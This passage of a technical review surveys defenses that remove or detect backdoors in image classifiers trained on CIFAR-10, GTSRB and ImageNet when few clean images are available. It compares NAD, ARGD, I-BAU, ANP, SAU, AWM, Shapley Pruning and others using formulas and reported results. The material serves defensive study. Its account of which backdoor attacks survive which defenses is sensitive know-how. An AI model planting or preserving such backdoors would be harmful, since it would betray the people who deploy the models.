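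A defender with few clean images has two poor options for the teacher. As the set shrinks, a fine-tuned teacher keeps more of the backdoor, and a teacher trained from scratch classifies less accurately.

One BadNets result suggests that the student can still end up with less of the backdoor than the teacher. In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) compared fine-tuning with NAD on GTSRB, using 2,500 clean images. For BadNets, the fine-tuned model had an ASR of 99.99% and the NAD student 9.22%. For SIG, the figures were 96.59% and 96.64%, so distillation did not help. The fine-tuned models may not match NAD's actual teachers, because the defenses ran for 100 epochs (passes over the clean set).

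The second problem is the student's own training. Li and colleagues recorded the student after each epoch while removing BadNets with 5% clean data.

| | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 100% | 85.86% |
| After epoch 1 | 1.36% | 47.25% |
| After epoch 2 | 9.81% | 77.91% |
| After epoch 3 | 5.12% | 81.12% |
| After epoch 5 | 4.21% | 81.55% |

NAD damages the whole classifier in the first epoch, then uses the clean images to rebuild it. With 2,500 images, the network recovers most of its accuracy within two more epochs. A smaller clean set provides less training data for that recovery.

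A smaller set also means fewer weight updates. Li and colleagues trained for ten epochs in batches of 64, which comes to about 400 updates with 2,500 images. On the same schedule, 500 images would give only 80. Some of the decline at 1% may therefore come from shorter training rather than less varied images.

Training for longer would restore the number of updates, but when Li and colleagues continued for 20 epochs, the student overfitted to the teacher, which still had part of the backdoor. Repeating the procedure five times did not help, and the ASR sometimes rose by about 2%. They recommend stopping once validation accuracy has not improved noticeably for a few epochs, which in their tests happened around the fifth epoch. With only ten held-out images, however, accuracy can change only in steps of ten percentage points, which is too coarse to show when to stop.

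### Attention relation graph distillation

*Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ARGD, a method meant to extract more information from each clean image. NAD compares the teacher and student one layer group at a time. ARGD also compares the relations between layers.

For each image, ARGD treats the attention maps of a network's layer groups as the nodes of a graph. The edge between two nodes is the distance between their maps, after resizing them to the same dimensions:

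E(i, j) = ‖Aᵢ − Aⱼ‖

Three losses train the student to match the teacher's graph. The node loss compares corresponding student and teacher maps, as NAD does. The edge loss is the average of (E_T(i, j) − E_S(i, j))² over all pairs of layer groups. The embedding loss compares every student map with every teacher map and gives more weight to pairs the method has learned to treat as related. A network with three layer groups has three node comparisons, three edge comparisons and nine embedding comparisons per image.

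Xia and colleagues tested how much each part contributed with 5% clean data on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning alone left an average ASR of 6.29% across six attacks. The node loss lowered it to 5.70%, the edge loss to 3.03%, and the embedding loss to 2.41%. Most of the gain therefore came from comparing relations between layers. They then varied the size of the clean set. Each table cell gives the average ASR followed by clean accuracy.

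| Clean data | Images | Fine-tuning | NAD | ARGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 7.78% / 76.04% | 6.38% / 64.06% | 3.58% / 76.57% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 6.29% / 79.31% | 5.70% / 79.04% | 2.41% / 80.38% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 6.66% / 80.75% | 5.18% / 80.69% | 3.01% / 81.21% |
| 20% | 10,000 | 4.38% / 82.17% | 3.91% / 82.31% | 2.64% / 82.52% |

The backdoors in this experiment were much easier to remove than those in Li and colleagues' tests, so an ASR of 3.58% with 500 images is not evidence of a tenfold improvement on NAD's original 35.93%. Fine-tuning alone lowered the ASR to 7.78% with the same 500 images, but only to 37.36% with 2,500 images in their tests.

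One likely reason is that Xia and colleagues poisoned 20% of the data for five of the six attacks, while Li and colleagues poisoned between 5% and 10%. Two of the attacks were also weak before any defense. Clean Label succeeded only 45.94% of the time and Blend 79.42%, which lowered the average starting success rate to 87.53%.

With a 1% clean set, ARGD's ASR is 4.2 percentage points lower than fine-tuning's in the same experiment, and its accuracy is half a point higher. Its accuracy advantage over NAD is much larger. The accuracy of NAD's student fell from 81.66% to 64.06%, as one would expect if 500 images are too few to rebuild a damaged network.

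The attacks also differed in ways the averages don't show. With 5% clean data, the ASR after ARGD ranged from 0.12% for Blend to 5.32% for Clean Label, which had been the weakest attack before the defense. Xia and colleagues give only the average for 1%, the smallest size they tested, so their table does not show whether one attack still worked well at that size.

ARGD also depends less than NAD on a good teacher. Xia and colleagues trained four teachers of different sizes on 5% of the data, with accuracies between 62% and 69%, and used them to defend against the Clean Label attack. With NAD, every student was about two to three points less accurate than its teacher, while with ARGD the students were six to nine points more accurate and had an ASR between 4.55% and 5.46%.

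### Nine attacks at a nominal 1%

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, CVPR 2026) tested NAD as one of several baselines against nine attacks on CIFAR-10. It used ResNet-18, a larger and more accurate network than the one in the earlier studies. The clean set is labeled 1%, but its size is unclear because the description of the experiments gives 1% of the test set (100 images, or ten per class), while the description of the defender gives about 1% of the training set (500 images).

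| Attack | ASR before | ASR after NAD | Accuracy before | Accuracy after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.00% | 1.44% | 96.36% | 95.98% |
| WaNet (warps the image) | 96.91% | 2.71% | 93.10% | 95.46% |
| Blend | 100% | 3.50% | 96.57% | 95.48% |
| Trojan | 100% | 9.83% | 96.67% | 92.94% |
| SIG | 99.73% | 11.19% | 96.39% | 89.66% |
| Dynamic (trigger varies with the image) | 93.76% | 21.60% | 96.56% | 91.23% |
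| Clean Label | 93.76% | 32.93% | 94.91% | 94.79% |
| LIRA (learned, invisible trigger) | 91.06% | 33.44% | 92.87% | 86.13% |
| DFST (acts on internal features) | 100% | 91.73% | 96.56% | 66.27% |
| Average | 96.80% | 23.15% | 95.55% | 89.77% |

The average ASR of 23.15% is not representative of any of these attacks. NAD nearly eliminated three of them, but against DFST it lowered the classifier's accuracy by 30 percentage points and left the backdoor almost intact. DFST belongs to a group of attacks that plant the backdoor by optimizing the network's intermediate features, the same features that NAD's attention maps summarize.

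NAD did better on the attacks it was originally tested against. The five that Li and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 averaged 11.8%, and the other four averaged 37.4%. A study of only the older attacks would therefore make NAD look much more reliable with little data.

The 1.44% ASR for BadNets conflicts with Yue and colleagues' finding that 1% clean data barely helped against the same type of attack. A later section on checking defenses covers why results for the same method vary so much between papers.

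Yang, Xu and colleagues also report an average ASR of 5.96% for NAD on ImageNet, again with nominally 1% clean data. This is weak evidence that NAD works on large datasets. The ImageNet average leaves out DFST and Dynamic, and NAD's average ASR on CIFAR-10 for the seven remaining attacks was 13.6%. The ImageNet results also appear to come from a small subset of the dataset. NAD's accuracies are all multiples of 1/1,200 and its ASRs are all multiples of 1/1,100, as expected with 12 classes of 100 test images each.

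### Repairing the model or training a fresh one

In NAD and ARGD, the student starts as a copy of the backdoored model, so training has to remove the backdoor from its weights. The defender can instead train a new network with the backdoored model as its teacher. This student starts without a backdoor but has to learn the whole task. If all the training images are clean, the trigger never appears, and the student may never learn the backdoor.

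Pang and colleagues use a compromise between the two. Their student is a copy of the backdoored model with about 20% of its weights replaced by random values. They replace only 1% in the earliest layers, which detect simple shapes and textures that the student still needs, and 27% in the last blocks, where randomizing breaks more of the link between trigger and target class. The student then learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. For each image, both networks turn their raw class scores z into probabilities:

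p(k) = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature T controls how evenly the probability spreads over the classes. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The loss does not use the correct labels, so the defender does not have to label the images. NAD needs labels to fine-tune the teacher and to train the student.

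With 2,500 unlabeled CIFAR-10 images, this method left an average ASR of 3.74% across six attacks, compared with 11.26% for NAD with the same number of labeled images. Clean accuracy was nearly equal, at 91.59% and 91.82%. The ASR gap was much larger on GTSRB, where the unlabeled method left 0.54% and NAD left 31.83%. NAD's labels did help clean accuracy there, which rose from 97.91% before the defense to 99.83%, while the unlabeled method lowered it to 97.05%.

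The images don't need labels, which makes them easier to collect, but they must be free of triggers. The backdoored teacher would assign an image with a trigger to the target class, and the student would learn to do the same. The method also needs many images. Pang and colleagues tried between 500 and 5,000, and in most cases both accuracy and ASR got worse with fewer. Later sections cover unrelated photographs and generated images as possible sources.

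Xu and colleagues explain that a fresh student needs so much data because each image gives it only one probability per class to match, which is ten numbers for CIFAR-10. On a CIFAR-10 model with a Clean Label backdoor, they compared ordinary distillation with training a new network from scratch. Both lost noticeable accuracy on small clean sets, and distillation's advantage grew with the number of images.

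Their method, MEDIC, trains a new network of the same design and makes it match the original's internal neurons as well, which gives many more values per image. Matching all of them faithfully tends to copy the backdoor too. MEDIC therefore weights each neuron by how unusually active it is on the image and by how strongly it affects the classification:

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) × ((fᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x)) / σᵢ)²

Here fᵢ and gᵢ are the activations of neuron i in the original and the new network, σᵢ is the usual spread of that neuron's activation, and wᵢ(x) is its weight for image x. Training combines this loss with the ordinary classification loss, so MEDIC needs labels.

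Across nine types of backdoor, MEDIC lowered the average ASR to 8.5% and reduced accuracy by about 2%. Without the importance weights, the ASR was 36%, even though the new network was randomly initialized and trained only on clean images. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024) also found that some backdoors survive distillation on clean data.

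## Do fine-tuning, pruning and trigger reconstruction degrade in the same way?

Fine-tuning, pruning and trigger reconstruction degrade differently when clean images are scarce. A defense can leave the backdoor in place, or it can remove the backdoor but ruin the classifier's accuracy. The difference matters because a defender who doesn't have the trigger can measure only the loss of accuracy.

Plain fine-tuning can leave the backdoor working or reduce accuracy. In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025), Adithya, Samavedam and colleagues fine-tuned six backdoored CIFAR-10 models for 35 epochs at a low learning rate. Clean accuracy rose in all six, but four of the backdoors still worked more than 83% of the time. In the tests by Xia and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuning on a smaller clean set lowered accuracy more than it raised ASR. In the 2023 ImageNet case, Schneider and colleagues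 needed about 40% of the clean data to remove a backdoor by fine-tuning alone.

### How I-BAU and ANP use clean images

I-BAU, a trigger-reconstruction method, looks for a single change that makes the model misclassify as many clean images as possible when added to all of them. It then fine-tunes the model to label the changed images correctly. With θ for the model's weights and Δ for the change, it solves

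min over θ, max over Δ: average of L(f(x + Δ; θ), y)

Here f is the model, L is the classification loss, and a limit on the size of Δ keeps the change small. If the trigger is a fixed pattern that works on any image, it should be among the most damaging changes, so the search should find it or another change with the same effect.

The most damaging pattern, Δ, shifts as the model's weights change. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, note that training directly against each pattern gives very unstable results. I-BAU therefore uses a gradient that accounts for how Δ shifts with the weights.

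Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) perturbs the network instead of the images, multiplying each neuron's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ. It chooses small values of δ and ξ that maximize error on the clean images. In a backdoored network, this tends to push clean images toward the target class, because the neurons that carry the backdoor are especially sensitive to these changes.

ANP then assigns each neuron a mask value m by solving

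min over m: α × L(m) + β × max over δ, ξ: L(m + δ, ξ)

The first term is the loss on clean images with the mask applied, and the second is the loss when the masked network is also perturbed. The constants α and β weight the two terms. ANP prunes the neurons with low mask values and leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

### Results from 5,000 images down to ten

In *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, Chai and Chen (2022) tested both defenses on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned. The table shows their results for BadNets. Before any defense, the ASR was 97.90% and clean accuracy was 87.83%.

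| Clean images | ASR after I-BAU | Accuracy after I-BAU | ASR after ANP | Accuracy after ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 11.26% | 86.41% | 10.18% | 85.56% |
| 500 | 35.61% | 84.88% | 11.15% | 83.39% |
| 200 | 83.89% | 82.38% | 11.53% | 83.52% |
| 100 | 97.82% | 78.80% | 11.42% | 81.48% |
| 50 | 98.92% | 73.84% | 11.21% | 81.09% |
| 10 | 97.33% | 60.18% | 32.83% | 60.35% |

Chai and Chen count a backdoor as removed when the attack success rate (ASR) is below 15%, because they expect an ASR of about 10% even without a backdoor.

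As the number of clean images falls, I-BAU stops removing the backdoor long before the classifier's accuracy collapses. With 200 images, the model lost only about five points of accuracy, but the attack success rate (ASR) was 83.89%. The change was even sharper for other attacks. Against Trojan-SQ, which uses a square trigger, the ASR was 10.38% with 500 images and 99.94% with 200. Averaged over the five attacks that Chai and Chen tested, the ASR was 16% with 500 images, 57% with 200 and 95% with 50.

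Chai and Chen attribute I-BAU's decline to fine-tuning on a small set, which can damage information the network needs for clean images. This explains the lost accuracy better than it explains the surviving backdoor. The search for Δ may also contribute. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so many patterns could fool the model on 50 images without resembling the trigger. The network could learn to resist those patterns and still respond to the real trigger.

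However, a search with very few images can still be useful. Chai and Chen's Adversarial Weight Masking, which the next section covers, also reconstructs a pattern but scales down existing weights instead of fine-tuning them. With ten images, it reduced the ASR of the same BadNets model to 8.98%.

ANP works against BadNets with as few as 50 clean images. With ten, the perturbed network spreads its predictions almost evenly over the classes instead of favoring the target class, so the perturbation no longer shows which neurons to prune. ANP then removes useful neurons and leaves part of the backdoor. The paper's tables differ on ANP's results with ten images, and one gives an ASR of 34.38% and an accuracy of 53.26%, so the exact figures are uncertain.

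The BadNets results also understate how much ANP can lower accuracy. With 50 images, ANP lowered accuracy by seven points on BadNets and by 16 to 19 points on the other four attacks. A larger set did not always remove the backdoor. Against Trojan-WM, whose trigger is a watermark, ANP left an ASR of 38.48% with 5,000 images and 9.33% with 50, but accuracy was 85.72% with 5,000 images and only 70.52% with 50.

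Network size also matters. Chai and Chen repeated the tests on a small VGG network with six convolutional layers. Against BadNets, ANP lowered accuracy from 85.98% to 77.34% with 5,000 images and to 49.81% with 50. They explain that when a network uses batch normalization, which rescales each channel's activity, ANP cuts off a whole channel for each neuron it prunes. This hurts a small network more because it has fewer channels.

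I-BAU, by contrast, needed fewer images on the smaller network, VGG. With 200 images, it brought the ASR below 15% for four of the five attacks on VGG, but for none on ResNet-18. The fifth attack, which uses an invisible trigger called l₀-inv, still worked 95.50% of the time on VGG.

### Shared Adversarial Unlearning loses accuracy first

Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) also trains on altered images, but it searches for a separate change for each image. It looks for changes that make both the model under repair and a frozen copy of the backdoored model predict the same wrong class. Wei, Zhang and colleagues call these altered images shared adversarial examples.

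The method rests on a simple observation. If a triggered image still fools the repaired model, both models must assign it to the target class, so it is a shared adversarial example. Removing all such examples within the permitted size of change would therefore remove every trigger that fits within that size. SAU penalizes the repaired model with

−log(1 − p(ỹ))

where ỹ is the wrong class that the backdoored copy chose and p(ỹ) is the probability the repaired model gives it. The penalty falls whenever the repaired model moves away from that class, even if it does not choose the correct one. A second term, the usual classification loss on unaltered images, is meant to preserve clean accuracy.

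Wei, Zhang and colleagues tested SAU on CIFAR-10 against BadNets, Blended and LF, an attack with a smooth, low-frequency trigger. Each cell gives the ASR followed by clean accuracy. Their ASR excludes images of the target class, so fully removing the backdoor should bring it close to zero.

| Clean images | BadNets | Blended | LF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 95.03% / 91.32% | 99.92% / 93.47% | 99.28% / 93.19% |
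| 2,500 | 1.30% / 90.24% | 3.83% / 91.09% | 2.98% / 87.19% |
| 1,000 | 1.31% / 89.24% | 2.53% / 88.82% | 6.79% / 88.00% |
| 500 | 2.17% / 83.04% | 5.41% / 87.71% | 2.84% / 88.69% |
| 50 | 1.41% / 67.86% | 11.62% / 73.95% | 0.30% / 66.69% |
| 10 | 14.38% / 51.43% | 0.00% / 43.54% | 12.62% / 54.95% |

The ASR never exceeds 15%, but accuracy drops by 14 to 22 points as the number of trusted images falls from 500 to 50. With ten images, the repaired models misclassify about half of clean images, so their low ASRs are weak evidence of a successful repair. For example, the Blended model misclassifies more than half of all clean images but never assigns a triggered image to the target class. This may be because it now rarely predicts that class for any image.

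On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset, Wei, Zhang and colleagues replaced the penalty with a stricter one that requires the correct label for every altered image. Against BadNets, the ASR hardly changed, but accuracy was 37.21% instead of 50.60%. This suggests that the original penalty is less demanding because avoiding one wrong answer is easier to learn than giving the right answer for many altered images.

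Batch normalization can add to the damage. During training, it normally estimates the average and spread of each channel's activity from the current batch of images. A small set that mixes clean and altered images gives poor estimates, which can harm the model's performance on new images. Wei, Zhang and colleagues therefore kept these estimates fixed for SAU and I-BAU.

SAU can also fail for reasons unrelated to the number of clean images. It did not remove WaNet, the image-warping attack, from one of the Tiny ImageNet models. SAU's search allowed each pixel value to change by at most 0.2, while the WaNet trigger's largest change averaged 0.348. On CIFAR-10, where SAU worked, that average was 0.172.

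### Some defenses fail even with 2,500 clean images

A defense's performance with ample clean data is a useful baseline for judging how much a shortage harms it. Wei, Zhang and colleagues gave five non-distillation methods 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images each and tested them against seven attacks that poisoned 5% of the training data. The table shows the averages.

| Defense | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
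| None | 93.44% | 92.84% |
| Fine-Pruning | 68.64% | 92.77% |
| Neural Cleanse | 67.49% | 92.12% |
| ANP | 49.50% | 92.40% |
| I-BAU | 13.50% | 88.44% |
| SAU | 2.51% | 91.13% |

Fine-Pruning preserved accuracy but left four of the seven attacks with success rates above 87%. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) argue that ordinary training does not force a backdoor into separate neurons, so measuring activity on more clean images may not help.

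Neural Cleanse failed differently. It attempts a repair only if it first detects a backdoor in the model. In this test, it reduced the success rate of two attacks to about 1% and left the other five essentially unchanged.

ANP's average also combines very different results. ANP lowered the ASR to 3.10% or less for three attacks but left Blended at 98.00%. Its results also depend on the pruning cutoff. The benchmark software by Wu and colleagues chooses this cutoff by default by searching on the test set, which gives ANP information that a defender with few clean images lacks. Wei, Zhang and colleagues used the same fixed cutoff for every attack, which is more realistic.

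### Newer comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Yang, Xu and colleagues (CVPR 2026) tested four methods of this kind with a nominal 1% of clean data, which, as explained earlier, may mean 100 or 500 images on CIFAR-10. Each result below gives average ASR, then clean accuracy, over nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and seven on a small part of ImageNet.

| Defense | What it does | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
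| None | | 96.80% / 95.55% | 94.18% / 82.50% |
| Fine-Pruning | Prunes neurons that are inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes | 24.64% / 89.26% | 11.73% / 76.12% |
| I-BAU | Reconstructs a damaging change and fine-tunes against it | 15.94% / 90.16% | 30.71% / 79.48% |
| RNP | Makes the network forget clean images, partly restores it, and prunes the neurons this exposes | 13.56% / 93.00% | 1.39% / 79.57% |
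| MNP | Prunes neurons using information about their magnitude | 3.42% / 93.21% | 0.95% / 80.23% |

RNP first trains the model to do badly on clean images. This suppresses the neurons for normal classification but leaves the backdoor neurons largely intact, which makes the backdoor neurons easier to find. RNP's average attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 is misleading because it includes DFST, the attack on internal features, which still had an ASR of 99.86% after RNP. The other eight attacks averaged 2.8%.

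I-BAU's results varied more between attacks. On ImageNet, it reduced the attack success rate to 0.73% for BadNets but left it at 90.36% for Blend. The two newer pruning methods removed more backdoors than I-BAU on average, and lost less accuracy on both datasets.

Results from separate papers cannot be joined into one curve of ASR against set size, even for the same defense. On CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate, Yang, Xu and colleagues used Fine-Pruning to reduce the ASR of BadNets to 4.04% with no more than 500 images. Wei, Zhang and colleagues used 2,500 images, and the ASR was still 57.13%. One difference is that Yang, Xu and colleagues planted their backdoors in networks already trained to high accuracy on clean data. Such backdoors may be easier to remove than ones a network learns from the start.

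Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense (PGBD), from Adithya and colleagues, also fine-tunes the model but takes more guidance from the clean images. It summarizes each class by a prototype, a typical pattern of activity in the last convolutional layer, based on averages over the clean images. For a class c and the target class t, the vector P_t − P_c points from one prototype to the other. PGBD adds a penalty equal to the cosine similarity between this vector and the gradient of

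‖f(x) − P_c‖²

where f(x) is the layer's activity for an image x of class c. With respect to f(x), the gradient is 2(f(x) − P_c), so it points from the prototype toward the image. The penalty is therefore largest when the image's activity departs from its own class in the direction of the target class. The basic version needs to know the target class, which a method such as Neural Cleanse can estimate. Another version treats each class as the target in turn.

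Adithya and colleagues varied the amount of clean data given to PGBD and report no harm to accuracy and a nearly uniform drop in ASR. In a similar test, the contrastive method by Yue and colleagues lost at least 20% of its accuracy. PGBD may be stable because estimating a class average takes fewer images than fully describing the class. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so a 25-fold cut, from 250 images per class to ten, makes the error only about five times larger.

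Although PGBD is stable across set sizes, it does not preserve accuracy on every task. Across five datasets, its average ASR was below 7% for every type of trigger, but accuracy fell by about ten points on average against the Blended attack. On a face-recognition task with sunglasses as the trigger, accuracy fell from 93.33% to 71.67%.

### Detection leaves the weights alone

A defender who only wants to know whether a model has a backdoor does not need to repair it, so the model's weights and clean accuracy stay the same. Xiang and colleagues designed a detector for a user who has too few clean images to retrain the model and would discard the model if the detector flags it.

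For each ordered pair of classes, such as frog and airplane, the detector searches for a small change that makes the model assign most images of the first class to the second. It starts with no change and adjusts the pixels until a chosen share of the images, such as 80%, switches class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so this takes 90 searches. A pair affected by a backdoor needs a much smaller change than an ordinary pair because the trigger already provides a shortcut.

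The detector then tests whether the smallest change is suspiciously small. It takes the reciprocal of each change's size, so that a small change gives a large score. With K classes and a single target class, at most K − 1 pairs can involve the backdoor. The detector sets aside the K − 1 largest scores and uses the rest to estimate how scores behave in a normal model. The p-value is

p = 1 − G(r)^(K(K − 1))

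where r is the largest score and G(r) is the probability that a normal pair scores no higher. The exponent corrects for testing many pairs. If only one normal pair in 10,000 would score as high as r, then p for ten classes is 1 − 0.9999⁹⁰, or about 0.9%. At the usual 5% threshold, the detector would report a backdoor.

The detector uses the clean images only to compare the sizes of changes, so it does not need an exact copy of the trigger. But it does need more than one image per class. Xiang and colleagues build on an earlier finding that a single change that works on a whole class must be much larger than a change that works on one image. With one image per class, even a normal class pair would need only a small change, so the backdoor would stand out less. With ten images and an 80% requirement, the same change has to work on at least eight.

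Xiang and colleagues' detector is meant for triggers that make small, hard-to-see changes and for attacks with one target class. It can falsely report a backdoor when the model already confuses two classes, because a small change to an image is then enough to make the model assign it to the other class. They correct for this by estimating the confusion from the clean images, but that estimate is less reliable when there are only a few.

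Identifying the target class can also take little data. Logit-Margin Repulsion, a defense proposed by Yang, Xu and colleagues, makes the model forget a small batch of clean images and then checks which class it still favors. They report that this identified the right class in every test.

### What determines how much clean data a defense needs

One factor is how much of the network a defense can change. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only about 4,800 channels. I-BAU and SAU can change every weight in any direction, and ten images are too few to check whether those changes suit the rest of the data. ANP only selects which channels to keep. This explanation is consistent with ANP's better performance on ResNet-18 with 50 to 200 images, and with I-BAU needing less data on the small VGG network.

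A defense may need little data even if it has many adjustable values, as long as it can only make limited changes. Adversarial Weight Masking has one multiplier for every weight, far more values than ANP, but it does better with ten images. Its multipliers stay between zero and one, so it can weaken connections but cannot strengthen them or reverse their sign.

The other factor is whether a defense uses the clean images to train the model or only to make a choice, such as which neurons to prune or whether to classify the model as backdoored. Training has to preserve the correct answer for every kind of input, including kinds missing from the clean set. Making a choice only requires that the right option stand out from the others.

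FLTrust, a defense by Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), applies the same idea to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model and send their updates to a server. The server computes its own update from a small trusted sample and gives more weight to participants whose updates point in a similar direction. The model learns the task from the participants' data, so the trusted sample does not have to be enough to learn the whole task.

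Choosing which neurons to prune takes less data only if the signal used separates backdoor neurons from the rest. Fine-Pruning's activity measure failed against several attacks with 2,500 images, while ANP's signal worked against BadNets with 50. Many pruning methods also fine-tune the network afterwards to recover lost accuracy, which requires enough clean images to train on.

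## Can a defense work with one clean image per class?

Several defenses have removed backdoors from small image classifiers using one clean image per class (ten images for CIFAR-10). The repaired classifiers lost from almost nothing to 21 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the defense and the attack. Most tests used attacks with a single target class and attackers who had not prepared for the defense.

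### Masking weights with ten images

Chai and Chen designed Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM) for the setting where ANP and I-BAU break down. It gives each weight a multiplier between zero and one, called a mask, and solves

min over m: α × L(f(x; m ⊙ θ), y) + β × max over Δ: L(f(x + Δ; m ⊙ θ), y) + γ × ‖m‖₁

Here θ stands for the network's weights, m for the masks, and ⊙ for multiplying each weight by its mask. The first term is the loss on clean images. The second is the loss on the same images after adding Δ, a reconstructed trigger whose total size ‖Δ‖₁ is at most τ. The third is the sum of the masks, which pushes them toward zero.

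Training alternates between two steps. In the inner step, Δ starts at zero and changes over several updates to raise the loss on the clean images. If it grows larger than τ, AWM scales it down. The defender does not know the target class, so any misclassification counts. In the outer step, Δ stays fixed while the masks change to lower the whole objective. The next round searches for a new Δ, because the masked network may have a different weak spot. (The published pseudocode has the signs of both updates reversed, so anyone implementing AWM should follow the objective.)

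Chai and Chen gave AWM one random image per class, with random flips and crops for variety. The table shows the results for ResNet-18.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after AWM | Accuracy before | Accuracy after AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.90% | 8.98% | 87.83% | 76.46% |
| Trojan-SQ (square) | 99.61% | 10.68% | 88.27% | 78.26% |
| Trojan-WM (watermark) | 99.96% | 8.66% | 88.00% | 74.28% |
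| l₀-inv (invisible) | 100% | 10.18% | 88.23% | 69.94% |
| l₂-inv (invisible) | 99.86% | 10.64% | 88.51% | 76.60% |

Every attack success rate is close to the 10% that Chai and Chen expect from a model without a backdoor. Accuracy on clean images drops by an average of 13 points. They call this loss minimal, but it roughly doubles the error rate, from 12% to 25%.

The loss of accuracy was at least as large on smaller networks. With ten images, AWM brought the ASR below 14% in all eight tests on ShuffleNet V2 and MobileNet V2, two networks designed for devices with little computing power. Accuracy fell by 13 to 15 points on ShuffleNet and by 13 to 21 points on MobileNet.

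Chai and Chen started from ANP and added the parts of AWM one at a time to see which ones matter. These are the averages over the five attacks on ResNet-18 with ten images.

| Version | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 36.5% | 60.5% |
| With a soft mask on every weight | 12.4% | 66.8% |
| With the trigger search as well | 11.8% | 75.7% |
| With the penalty on the masks (full AWM) | 9.8% | 75.1% |

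The soft masks, which can weaken a connection without cutting off a whole channel, account for most of the drop in ASR. Most of the recovered accuracy comes from the trigger search, which replaces ANP's neuron perturbation because that method is unreliable with ten images.

The effect of the penalty is too small to trust. Without the penalty, AWM reached 80.38% accuracy on BadNets in the first experiment but 66.32% in a second experiment in the same paper, apparently with the same settings. That 14-point gap is larger than any effect of the penalty in the first experiment. AWM's results for l₀-inv are similarly erratic, with an ASR of 25.73% for 50 images but 10.18% for ten. With so few images, the results may depend heavily on which ones the defender has.

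The size limit on Δ has a clearer effect. Without it, the average ASR with ten images rose to 20.6% and accuracy fell to 63.6%. An unlimited search can find patterns far larger than a real trigger, and masking the weights that respond to them damages normal classification. Chai and Chen recommend a limit τ between 50 and 1,000 for CIFAR-10 images. The watermark trigger had a size of about 115.

### Finding the neurons that carry the backdoor

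Shapley Pruning, introduced by Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021) in *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, reduces accuracy far less because it removes only about 1% of the neurons. It first reconstructs a trigger for each class by searching for a pattern and a mask that make the model assign clean images to that class. The search favors small masks, and the class with the smallest one is the suspected target, as in Neural Cleanse.

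The defender then pastes the reconstructed trigger onto the clean images and measures how much each neuron contributes to the trigger's success. Switching off one neuron at a time can be misleading. If either of two neurons is enough to make the backdoor work, removing only one changes nothing, so the test would miss both.

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a shared payoff among players, avoids this problem. Imagine switching off all the neurons one after another in some order. Neuron i's contribution in that order is the drop in ASR when its turn comes, and its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

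φᵢ = average over orders of (ASR just before removing i − ASR just after)

In the example, whichever of A and B is removed second causes the whole drop from 100% to 0%. Each is removed second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 50 percentage points. A neuron that plays no part in the backdoor has a value of zero.

A network with n neurons has n! possible orders, so Guan and colleagues sample only 50. To save time, they abandon an order once the ASR falls below a threshold such as 20%, since little of the backdoor is left to explain. Neurons later in that order get no score, because a zero would underestimate any important ones. After 30 random orders, the method puts the neurons with the highest estimates near the front more often, so that they are measured more.

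Guan and colleagues checked this shortcut against a much slower estimate based on 5,000 orders. Of the 50 neurons the shortcut ranked highest, 46 were among the slower estimate's top 70, compared with only 27 for an earlier way of speeding up the calculation.

The defender prunes the highest-ranked neurons and fine-tunes the network on the clean images. The table shows ASR followed by clean accuracy when the defender has one image per class.

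| Attack and dataset | No defense | Fine-Pruning | Neural Cleanse | Shapley Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 99.57% / 86.05% | 10.19% / 35.39% | 46.32% / 78.98% | 0.06% / 85.63% |
| BadNets, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% / 99.02% | 3.02% / 97.00% | 29.87% / 98.64% | 0.34% / 98.99% |
| BadNets, GTSRB | 99.60% / 97.03% | 6.16% / 96.26% | 4.76% / 96.69% | 0.49% / 96.94% |
| Trojan, GTSRB | 92.06% / 97.08% | 2.56% / 16.32% | 2.01% / 95.01% | 0.98% / 96.03% |
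| WaNet, GTSRB | 98.10% / 98.21% | 10.82% / 37.90% | 97.11% / 97.92% | 0.93% / 97.54% |
| Glasses as trigger, YouTubeFace | 100% / 98.39% | 0.05% / 90.70% | 64.34% / 98.49% | 0.60% / 95.94% |

Fine-Pruning is unpredictable with one image per class. In these six tests, it removed about 25% of the neurons, and the resulting accuracy ranged from 16% to 97%. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, Guan and colleagues saw its ASR fluctuate strongly during pruning with one image per class, and both methods did better with more data. They explain that so few images leave many normal neurons inactive, so low activity no longer distinguishes backdoor neurons from useful ones. Ten images are also too few for fine-tuning to repair the damage reliably.

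Shapley Pruning uses the images mainly to measure how often the reconstructed trigger works. Ten images give only a rough measurement, but averaging over many orders of removing neurons reduces the noise, and the method only has to find the few neurons that stand out.

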